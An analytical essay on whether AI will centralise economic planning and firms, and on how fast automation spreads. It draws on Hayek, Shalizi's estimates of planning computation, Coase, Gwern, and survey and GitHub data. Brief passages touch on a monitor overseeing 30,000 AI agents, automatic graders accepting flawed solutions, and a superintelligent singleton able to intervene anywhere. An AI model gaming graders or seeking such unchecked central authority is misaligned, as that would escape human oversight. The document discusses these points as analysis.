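The manager has a stronger incentive under central ownership when λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters' incentive is also at least as strong under central ownership, so central ownership produces more whenever this condition holds. If a manager could achieve a fifth of the value alone (α = 0.2), coordination has to make her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable (λ > 1.6) to meet the condition. If she could achieve half, the threshold is 2.5. Central ownership might still produce more below the threshold if headquarters' effort matters a great deal.

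Hayek's objection changes the result. Suppose each café is worthless without knowledge that only its manager has and can't pass on. Even if headquarters owns both sets of ovens, it can't use the other café when it deals with one manager, so the multiplier no longer affects the comparison. Central ownership takes away the manager's fallback and gives headquarters nothing in return, so local ownership always produces more.

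If AI can turn the manager's knowledge into records or model weights, headquarters can own it along with the ovens, and the first condition applies again. Machine-readable knowledge therefore favours the centre only when coordination is worth a lot and the local sites can achieve little by themselves.

Headquarters also has to be able to handle all that knowledge. With N similar sites, of which headquarters can process only K, central ownership is sure to produce more if

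λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For a chain of 100 cafés with α at 0.2, the threshold is about 1.2 if headquarters can process all 100, 2.4 if it can process 50, and 12 if it can process only ten. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise this capacity, K, because models can process hundreds of pages at once and retrieve facts from huge databases.

The paper doesn't estimate λ or α for any real industry, so its model shows the direction of AI's effect but not its size. The model also deals with ownership rather than detailed control, and a head office that owns every oven can still let local managers decide when to bake. Those managers matter in the model because they work harder for a bigger share. An AI manager might work just as hard without a share, which would remove the main benefit of local ownership.

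But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that if headquarters' own knowledge also becomes easy to transfer, local owners could acquire it and do without headquarters. A café owner with a copy of the chain's model would have most of the chain's knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect central control where sites depend heavily on one another, because somebody has to make the sites' decisions compatible.

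### Cookies, supermarkets and the cases that stay local

The paper's best example of detailed central control is the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies. In the 1980s, software at its headquarters used live forecasts of customer traffic to schedule when each shop should mix dough, bake, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. The company's co-founder said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Although selling cookies may be an unusually easy business to run this way, the chain did it without a superintelligence.

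Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central managers chose what each store would stock and how much. The four largest American retailers now make over 40% of sales, up from less than 15% in the 1970s. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig read these trends as early signs of centralisation, and cite research that links concentration to spending on information technology. The sales figures are weaker evidence than the cookie shops, because a bigger retailer doesn't necessarily give its stores less freedom. Walmart also still buys its goods from other companies and doesn't run their factories.

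Several kinds of decision could stay local even with very capable AI. Signal delay keeps the fastest decisions near the machines they control. Rare situations leave little data for a central model to learn from, and some people's tastes are too unusual to predict well. No plan covers everything, even a machine's, so the AI on the spot may need authority to act. Governments can also block mergers, keep data from crossing borders, or insist that a doctor or pilot make the final decision. Many people would want a human judge even if a machine's sentences were more consistent.

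Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of these exceptions to account for a shrinking share of the economy, although the decline may not be steady, because quick local reactions are especially valuable in turbulent times. The economist Heng-fu Zou, in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, replies that AI greatly strengthens some kinds of planning, such as logistics and monitoring, but that Hayek's argument still holds. The two positions are closer than they look, because a company could plan every delivery centrally and still rely on the market to find out what people want delivered.

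### How much computing a complete plan would take

Suppose all the knowledge did reach the centre. The planner would still have to work out what to do with it. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimates how long that would take, using the method that the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich helped to invent for the purpose. Linear programming finds the best plan when everything is proportional, so that twice as many towels need twice as much cotton. The best guarantee Shalizi gives for the number of steps is proportional to

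(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε),

where n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of limits on them, such as the supply of cotton, and ε is the error the planner will accept. If the limits multiply along with the goods, the work grows as n to the power 3.5. Doubling the goods then takes about 11 times as much work, since 2^3.5 is 11.3.

The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983, counting each type of ball-bearing and each size of brown shoe separately. In 2012 a desktop computer could solve a problem of that size in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumes it would take one second. But a plan that includes transport has to treat the same product in each place as a separate good, because a winter coat in Moscow is no use to somebody in Smolensk. He considers a thousand places a very conservative estimate.

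| Places in the plan | Quantities to choose | Increase in work | Time, if one place takes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 million | 1 | 1 second |
| 10 | 120 million | 3,200 times | 53 minutes |
| 100 | 1.2 billion | 10 million times | 116 days |
| 1,000 | 12 billion | 32 billion times | 1,000 years |

Accepting an imperfect plan saves a planner very little work with this method, because the work depends on the permitted error only through its logarithm. Allowing an error a thousand times larger, one part in a thousand instead of one in a million, only halves the work.

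Faster machines help more, though less than people might expect. In the same time, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about seven times as many goods, since 7.2^3.5 is roughly 1,000. Doing the thousand-year calculation in one second would take 35 doublings of computing speed, which Shalizi estimated would take another half-century at the usual pace of progress. With a million places instead of a thousand, it would take about 70 doublings.

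Better algorithms could reduce the computing time faster. If somebody found a practical method whose work grew as n to the power 2.5, the thousand years would fall to one year on the same computer. Algorithms have improved greatly before. The mathematician Martin Grötschel calculated that a production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold gain from better machines and methods combined. That was only one benchmark, however, and Shalizi saw no good reason to expect a general method fast enough to make central planning feasible.

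His formula is also an upper limit for problems of this kind, so a real economy might be easier to plan. It would be much easier if the economy split into independent parts that a planner could solve separately, but hospitals, bakeries and steel mills all compete for workers and electricity. A planner could ignore those connections and give each part to its own computer, but Shalizi points out that each computer would then be "something very much like a firm". Somebody would still have to coordinate them, perhaps through prices.

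Setting only the prices, as Lange and Lerner's planner would, doesn't avoid the difficulty, because as far as anyone knew in 2012, calculating the best prices is as hard as calculating the best plan. Shalizi cites a result by Rob Axtell that people trading in pairs can approach a set of balanced prices in a time that grows with the square of the number of goods, so doubling the goods takes four times the work, instead of eleven times for planning. But this method is a market, and the prices it reaches depend on who happened to trade with whom.

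Fixed costs make the planner's problem harder still. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and fuel however few passengers it carries, so flying half full doesn't halve the cost. Such costs are common, and no general method finds the best plan quickly when they are. They also undermine the usual proofs that markets are efficient, so they aren't purely an argument for markets.

The planner would also need to know what to aim for. A plan that produces more towels and fewer nappies is better only if the extra towels are worth more than the lost nappies, and someone has to set such values for billions of goods. Shalizi doubts that any dictator or parliament could do it. A superintelligence might manage it, but if it was meant to serve people, it would have to learn what they value. It could learn this partly from what they buy, though a poor person's purchases reflect their income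 more than their needs.

### Why better bargaining could shrink firms

Large companies already plan internally on a huge scale. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern responds to Shalizi's calculation by saying that we now have vast computing power that Soviet planners lacked, and that technology companies routinely plan with millions of variables. If planning works inside Amazon, it is reasonable to ask why one company doesn't plan everything.

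Ronald Coase gave the standard answer in 1937, starting from the fact that using a market has costs. A hospital that hires a cleaning contractor has to find one, agree a price, write a contract and check the work. If it employs its own cleaners, it avoids most of that but has to recruit, schedule and supervise them. Firms grow until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market.

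Whether AI makes a firm larger or smaller depends on which falls by a larger proportion, the cost of buying activities from outside or the cost of organising them inside. Suppose buying any activity costs $100 in searching and bargaining, while organising the nth activity inside costs n dollars, because managers become more stretched as the firm grows. The firm will take on 100 activities and buy the rest. If AI halves the cost of buying and changes nothing else, the firm shrinks to 50 activities. If AI also halves the cost of organising, the firm stays at 100. If AI instead cuts the cost of organising to a quarter while buying costs half as much, the firm grows to 200.

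Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, concentrate on the costs of buying. An AI agent can ask dozens of contractors for quotes at once, compare them, make the booking and keep checking the work, for little more than the price of the computing. They expect significant shifts in what firms make themselves and what they buy, along with new problems. Agents may flood sellers with requests, for instance, and sellers may make their prices harder to compare. Their analysis leaves out superintelligence and describes a nearer future in which each person or firm has its own agent.

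In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) focus more on the costs of organising. They think that what stops firms growing, such as slow communication and a dislike of work, may be specific to humans. A firm like Patel's, whose AI agents pool what they learn, would also improve as it grew, so the largest firm may have the lowest costs. If skills learned in one industry carry over to others, the firm could expand into those too.

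Both chapters could be right about the costs they study. Nobody has good evidence yet on which costs will fall further, so it is too early to forecast either one giant firm or millions of tiny ones. We may also learn little about central control by counting firms. If the hospital's purchasing agent and the contractor's sales agent were copies of the same model, they might reason almost identically despite being on opposite sides of a contract.

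That could also damage the market. Hadfield and Koh warn that when AI agents shop for people, prices reflect what people want only if markets are large and the agents' mistakes are independent and cancel out. If ten million copies of one model all overrated the same brand of mattress, they would raise its price even if no person preferred it. An economy with millions of separate buyers could then lose much of the advantage Hayek claimed for it.

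### An outside test for the planner

Gwern's main argument would apply even to a planner with unlimited computing power. A market compares offers, but firms have to work out those offers internally. A company can put its cleaning out to tender, for example, but the winning contractor still has to decide when, where and how to clean, and it does so without holding an auction among its janitors.

Inside a firm, managers judge decisions by quick measures such as the number of daily users or rooms cleaned. These arrive often enough to learn from, but they can mislead. A cleaning manager paid by the room will get many rooms cleaned badly. Bankruptcy is a much slower test and provides almost no detail, since a firm makes billions of decisions and learns only that it failed. But a firm can't avoid bankruptcy by arguing that it is doing well. Gwern thinks a good system needs both a fast internal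 process for thinking and a slow external one for removing whatever has gone wrong.

DeepMind trained AI players for a team version of the video game Quake in this way. Each of 30 agents learned from the points it earned during a match. These points were frequent but only loosely connected to winning. After each set of matches, altered versions of the better agents replaced the weaker ones, so an agent that had learned to collect points while its team lost would eventually be replaced.

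A superintelligence that owned the entire economy would have no rivals and couldn't go bankrupt in the ordinary sense, so its internal measures could drift for years. It might compensate by running experiments, such as giving two groups of hospitals different cleaning systems and counting infections. Experiments would work well for infections, which are a matter of fact, but less well for whether patients liked the hospital, especially if the planner also wrote the questionnaire. Leon Trotsky, whom both Shalizi and Gwern quote, complained that Stalin's officials behaved as if they had a universal mind. He wanted supply and demand to check their plans.

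Copying would make the outside test more effective. Gwern observes that good companies don't reproduce. A spin-off may inherit none of its parent's skill, so the best firms of one generation don't take over the next. An AI firm could copy its whole staff exactly, and owners could start a hundred slightly different versions and keep the ones that made money. That is an argument for having many competing firms, even if all their workers shared one design.

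### Planning after AGI

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu discussed fully automated firms and central planning in a 2025 interview with Patel. The three had previously worked on the idea of a firm run by copies of one executive. Asked whether central planning would be the best system after AGI, Erdil guessed "probably not" and said he didn't think anyone had worked through the question in much detail.

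They gave three reasons why central planning could work better than it used to. People have to observe and think in the same place, but AI can use simple sensors everywhere and do the processing at the centre. A chief executive's brain is about the same size as an employee's, whereas a central model could be many times larger than the models that carry out its plans. Finally, markets give people a reason to work hard and tell the truth, but that incentive may matter less if owners can shape what their AI workers want.

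Patel thought incentives mattered less than the difficulty of spreading one coherent vision through a large organisation. Erdil mostly agreed, but suggested that human firms may need a strong shared culture partly because their employees' interests differ. If so, a firm of well-aligned AIs could manage with less supervision from the centre, because its workers would already share the centre's goals. Erdil's third reason for planning would then also be a reason to leave the details to others.

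Erdil and Besiroglu object to central planning because the economy would grow along with the planner's abilities. Patel illustrated this with Apple, whose present computers could probably plan the economy of ancient Uruk, and might even improve it, but couldn't plan today's world economy. Similarly, a planner in 2100 might be able to run the economy of 2026 but not the economy of its own time.

Shalizi's exponent suggests that if the economy came to produce ten times as many kinds of goods, the planning work would grow about 3,200 times, so the planner would fall behind even if AI made a thousand times as much computing power available. Earlier in the interview, Besiroglu said that consumption grew mainly through a greater variety of products during the Industrial Revolution, and he expects the same from AI. An economy that made far more of the same goods would be much easier to plan, because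 larger quantities don't add to the number of choices in a plan.

### Intervening anywhere and intervening everywhere

These objections apply to a centre that decides everything. A centre that could change any decision but left most alone would avoid much of the difficulty. In a follow-up essay, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, Shalizi (2012) says that the obstacles to complete planning are a matter of scale, not principle, and that setting a few prices or intervening in existing firms avoids them. Central banks already do something like this when they set interest rates.

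Doubling the number of decisions doubles the computing a centre needs to check them one at a time against a fixed rule, but planning twice as many decisions together takes about eleven times as much computing. This difference is partly why Anthropic's monitor can keep up with 30,000 agents.

Suppose a superintelligence could take control of any cleaning robot in the world. On most nights it might do nothing, because the robots and the hospitals would manage without it. During an epidemic it might order every robot in one region to disinfect door handles twice as often. It would need to know about the epidemic and roughly what the extra work would cost, but not which floors drain badly, because the local controllers would still deal with those.

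Such interventions can go wrong when they use resources that are needed elsewhere. The extra cleaning would use up disinfectant that a food factory needed, and a centre that had looked only at hospitals wouldn't foresee the shortage. Prices would convey some of that information if the centre let them rise. The more often the centre intervened, and the more its orders affected one another, the closer its job would come to the full planning problem.

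For anyone worried about power, though, the centre's ability to intervene anywhere may be enough to cause concern. Bostrom's singleton needs that kind of authority over major matters but doesn't need to run the details. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that economic centralisation can bring political centralisation. A ruler can cut off one city's bread without planning the bread supply. Local managers who know that the centre can overrule them may also start guessing what it wants. The centre would then influence many decisions it had never examined, so counting only its direct orders would underestimate its control.

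## Whether specialisation changes the economic forecast

How fast AI takes over jobs depends more on how much preparation each job needs before a machine can do it than on who gives the orders. Specialisation is central to the forecast if every job requires its own data, engineering and equipment, because automation then has to spread one job at a time. If a general system can do most jobs as soon as it exists, or can build the specialised machines itself, specialisation matters less to the forecast and affects the cost of automation more than its timing.

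### A thousand jobs

Suppose an economy has 1,000 kinds of job and its engineers can finish 50 automation projects a year. If each job needs its own project, automating them all will take 20 years. If a general system covers 900 of the jobs on the day it appears, the remaining 100 will take two years.

The general system can save slightly more time than that while doing few of the jobs itself. Suppose it can do only 100 of them, but it speeds up engineering so much that 500 projects finish each year. The other 900 jobs then take 1.8 years.

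| What the general system does | Jobs it covers at once | Projects a year | Years to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (there isn't one) | 0 | 50 | 20 |
| Covers a few jobs | 100 | 50 | 18 |
| Covers most jobs | 900 | 50 | 2 |
| Covers a few jobs and builds specialists | 100 | 500 | 1.8 |

In the last row, 900 of the 1,000 jobs end up with a specialised machine, yet automation finishes slightly sooner than in the row above, where only 100 do. We could therefore learn very little about how quickly the economy was automated by counting its specialised machines. The speed depends much more on whether people have to build them. AI agents can already train a small model for about $35, but building a robot that makes beds also requires a factory.

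The two years start on the day the general system appears. If that day is 15 years away, separate projects will have automated 750 jobs by then. Most people would experience automation as happening job by job, even if a general system automated the remaining jobs.

### The part that stays slow

Most products need several kinds of work, so a job that nobody has automated can hold up all the others. Suppose opening a new hospital ward takes 100 weeks, of which 80 go on design, purchasing and paperwork and 20 on building. If AI does the desk work 100 times faster, the 80 weeks shrink to 0.8, but building still takes 20, so the whole project is only about 4.8 times faster, at 20.8 weeks.

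In general, if a fraction p of a process becomes s times faster, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. If robots also speed up 15 of the 20 weeks of building a hundredfold, p rises from 80% to 95% and the ward opens about 17 times faster than before. Without those robots, even instant desk work would only make it five times faster. The economist Charles Jones has derived the same ceiling for output as a whole, according to Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. If machines fully automate tasks that account for 80% of spending, output can grow at most fivefold.

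This gives specialised machines a larger role than the count of jobs suggests. Once a general system has sped up the desk work, making that work another ten times faster raises the overall gain only from 4.8 to just under 5, but adding a good building robot raises it to 17. The last 100 jobs could therefore be worth more than most of the first 900. Companies might also get round a slow step, for example by ordering the ward in ready-made sections from a factory.

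### Research first, or ordinary jobs first

In many forecasts, AI automates research before most other work. Automated researchers would improve AI itself, and the improved AI would then solve robotics, medicine and everything else. Reed (2026) disputes this forecast in *The Goodhart Singularity* but describes several versions of it. In one of them, the scenario *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to outdoing the best humans at every cognitive task within a year.

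Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes a scenario in which the superintelligence next works out how to make robots that do physical work as well as people. Many growth models predict growth of 20% a year or more once machines can do every task, and at that rate an economy doubles in less than four years. Specialisation makes little difference to this forecast, because the superintelligence would design whatever specialised machines the economy needs.

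Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expect growth to come from AI doing ordinary work in many firms. Besiroglu told Patel, in *AGI is still 30 years away*, that talking about an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities all changed at the same time, and engines would have had much less effect without those changes.

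Labour productivity in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, according to Erdil and Matthew Barnett in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They attribute about 0.4 percentage points of that, roughly a fifth, to public and private research and development. About half came from giving workers more equipment and buildings. Much of the rest came from things like better management and learning on the job.

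They also note that 1% more labour raises output in the American economy by about 0.6%, which they think is probably about five times the effect of 1% more research. They conclude that automating ordinary labour would create the most value, because it is what the economy currently spends the most on.

However, that comparison uses equal percentages, and the country spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Suppose a company has enough AI workers to add 1% to all labour. In ordinary jobs, they would raise output by about 0.6%. If they all did research instead, they would increase research labour by about 20%. By Erdil and Barnett's ratio, that would eventually raise output by about 2%, provided laboratories and equipment grew too. Their figures therefore show where most of the money is, but not that the next AI worker is best employed there. They have a good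 reply, which is that companies would still sell most of their AI for ordinary work because most of the benefit of research goes to people other than the company that paid for it.

Erdil and Barnett also argue that a researcher's job involves much more than reasoning. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of the 14 tasks on a standard list of what medical scientists do. Only one of those six was among the five most important tasks, which included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. They argue that an AI that could do the whole job would need such a wide range of abilities that it could probably do most other jobs too. They therefore expect waves of automation in ordinary jobs before AI fully takes over research.

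This doesn't rule out AI taking over the part of research that happens on computers, including much of AI research. Erdil and Barnett expect that process to run short of computing power for experiments. They calculate that self-improvement would fizzle out before software became ten times more efficient if thinking and experiments could replace each other only as easily as labour and machinery do in American factories. But they concede that nobody has a good estimate of how easily they can do so in AI research. They also argued that automating parts of research had not sped science up dramatically. That argument is less convincing for AI research now that METR has found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, though it may still hold for medicine.

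Erdil's dates may also be too late. In the 2025 interview with Patel, he guessed that AI would be able to do everything a remote worker does by around 2045. Besiroglu's guess was somewhat earlier. They reasoned that AI had gained one major ability about every three years, that several were still missing, including staying coherent over a long job, and that the computing power needed to reach them was getting harder to add. A year later, copies of Claude rewrote Bun in 11 days. Sumner had to keep correcting them, so they hadn't fully learned to stay coherent, but AI seems to be gaining that ability faster than the two men expected.

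Neither forecast depends on how specialised the machines are. Besiroglu says in New Savanna's *The concept of superintelligence just isn't that useful* (2025) that growth could speed up drastically without any system that beats people at everything, and that a superintelligence too slow or expensive to run might not speed it up at all. He expects AI systems to be very diverse. In the LessWrong discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a co-author writes that AIs will eventually match people across the full range of tasks "either collectively or individually", and doesn't think this undermines the argument. Either a single model working in a million firms or a million specialised models would count as broad automation.

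### Practice that only the world can provide

Reed gives a reason to expect automation to spread slowly even if AI research becomes fully automated. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. An AI that improved itself inside a data centre would have to aim at tests, so it might become very good at them without becoming much better at the jobs the tests are meant to represent.

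Reed starts from the claim that AI, like people, gets good at what it can practise. For most jobs the internet contains plenty of advice but few records of anyone doing the work. His example is the card game Dominion, which Claude can write about persuasively but doesn't play very well. Programming is the main exception, because the code on the internet is the work itself. He suggests asking how well AI would program if the internet had never existed, and thinks AI is in roughly that position for most other jobs today.

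Supporters of the research-first forecast could answer that a better AI would learn from less data. Reed replies that even a huge improvement achieves nothing if the relevant data doesn't exist. Supporters could also suggest simulating the practice, but then the AI has to judge its own success at a job it doesn't yet understand. Reed mentions a software repair test in which human maintainers would have rejected almost half the solutions that automatic graders accepted. If the job is running a restaurant, the AI also needs to know what customers will like, and nobody knows that until the restaurant opens. This is close to Hayek's argument against central planning, applied to training.

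A system might instead leave the data centre with few skills but a superhuman ability to learn. Reed doubts that automated researchers could tell which learning method was best without a wide variety of real problems to test them on. This argument is weaker than the rest of his case, because a laboratory can set aside thousands of games, programs and puzzles that a model has never seen and measure how quickly it learns them. Those wouldn't include running a restaurant, but researchers could still use them to tell which of two methods learns faster.

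Tests on robots by Nguyen and colleagues provide some support for Reed's view of practice. The robots mostly failed at tasks they hadn't trained for, but some did well after 100 demonstrations of each task. But if each of the 1,000 jobs consisted of 100 such tasks, and each demonstration took five minutes, recording them all would take about 830,000 hours, or roughly 420 people working for a year. A large AI company could afford that, though it couldn't get five years' experience of running a restaurant as quickly.

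The practice can also happen in many places at once. If every job needs a year of real experience, a company that deploys its model in one industry after another will take a very long time, but one that deploys it in a thousand kinds of workplace at the same time could finish in about a year. Reed thinks AI companies may well take over industries one by one, and much depends on whether customers agree to share their data. He thinks those who hold such data have more power than they realise.

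His argument implies that job-specific data matters, but not that specialised models do. All the experience could go into a single general model, which would learn restaurant work one year and drone design the next. An economist watching from outside would see automation spread job by job and might wrongly infer that each job had its own AI.

### More code than software

Programming should be the easiest place to see AI's effect on output, since general models have had the most practice at it. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because a developer from the same week might also have been using AI without the researchers knowing.

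The table gives the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. The agents in the last column write and edit code while the developer supervises.

| Outcome | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Changes submitted for review | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
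| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Agents that work alone added another 34 percentage points to commits, for a total increase of about 180%, while total releases rose by only about 30%. Demirer and colleagues give no figure for the effect of these agents on releases, so the fairest comparison is between the 30% rise in releases and the rise of about 140% in commits without them.

The developers chose when to adopt AI and may have done so when they were about to be busy anyway. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two tools that don't use AI. One had no lasting effect, and the other raised commits by 23%, far less than the supervised agents did.

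They attribute the gap between code and releases to the work people still do at each later stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to ship. They fit a model to the autocomplete results and find that extra code is a very poor substitute for this work. If their formula is applied at each of the five later stages, unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%. The formula assumes that developers don't spend the time they save on reviewing, so the true limit is probably higher. It also covers a tool that helps only with writing code, and agents have already done better by helping with the later stages.

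App stores show a similar pattern. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month until early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps collected roughly the same total number of ratings in their first three months. The share of apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps aren't reaching users in meaningful numbers. That may be a little harsh, since the number of apps that reach ten ratings can rise while their share falls. With these percentages, that number rose if the monthly total went from 40,000 to more than 60,000.

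These results show that bottlenecks are real, but not whether specialised AI would remove them. A model trained only to review code might help, but so might a better general model whose code needed less review. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, without anyone training a new model for each developer's project. This is weak evidence for the general model, because commits are an early stage of software development and the study can't show whether releases would follow. It also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, and it measures quality only indirectly.

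### What companies scale and what they pay for

Across the wider economy, companies are using more AI without reporting much more profit from it. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) is based on a survey of 1,719 people, conducted for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Among organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% were scaling AI agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at about 22%.

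Only 37% of respondents said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit. IT Brief Australia reports 39% for the 2025 survey, so the share has barely changed. The same bottlenecks could explain the low share, but so could the cost of the AI or the time it takes to reorganise a company. Respondents were also giving their own estimates, and may not know how much of a year's profit came from AI.

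IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of respondents were scaling agents in IT and 10% in software engineering, but only 3% in manufacturing. The manufacturing figure may be low partly because factories use other kinds of AI. The survey defined agents as systems built on foundation models, so a camera system trained only to spot faulty bottles wouldn't count, however many factories used it. The figures may therefore exaggerate how unevenly automation is spreading from job to job.

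Tinkoff and colleagues also asked about chatbots and specialised AI tools separately. They compared a small group of high performers, who attribute significant value and at least 5% of operating profit to AI, with everyone else.

| Share scaling each kind of tool | High performers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 77% | 45% |
| Specialised AI tools | 44% | 24% |
| Software coding agents | 40% | 20% |

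High performers use more of both specialised and general AI tools, so the comparison doesn't favour specialised tools over general ones. There were only 92 high performers, and they may have had more to spend on AI because they were already doing well.

These figures count organisations, so a company that gives every employee a chatbot counts the same as one that spends ten times as much on a medical imaging system. In the survey, 28% of respondents said their organisations spent more than a tenth of their technology budget on AI, but that figure combines general and specialised products.

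Even a full breakdown of spending would be hard to interpret. Suppose a hospital pays $100 for a specialised clinical assistant, and the company that makes it pays $40 of that to the developer of the general model inside. That $40 would be recorded both as part of the hospital's spending on a specialised product and as the developer's revenue from a general one, so adding the two figures would count it twice.

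Coding agents complicate the accounts further. In the survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with such agents. A hospital that builds its own program for scheduling cleaners this way spends more on a general model and less on specialised software, but it still uses a specialised program.
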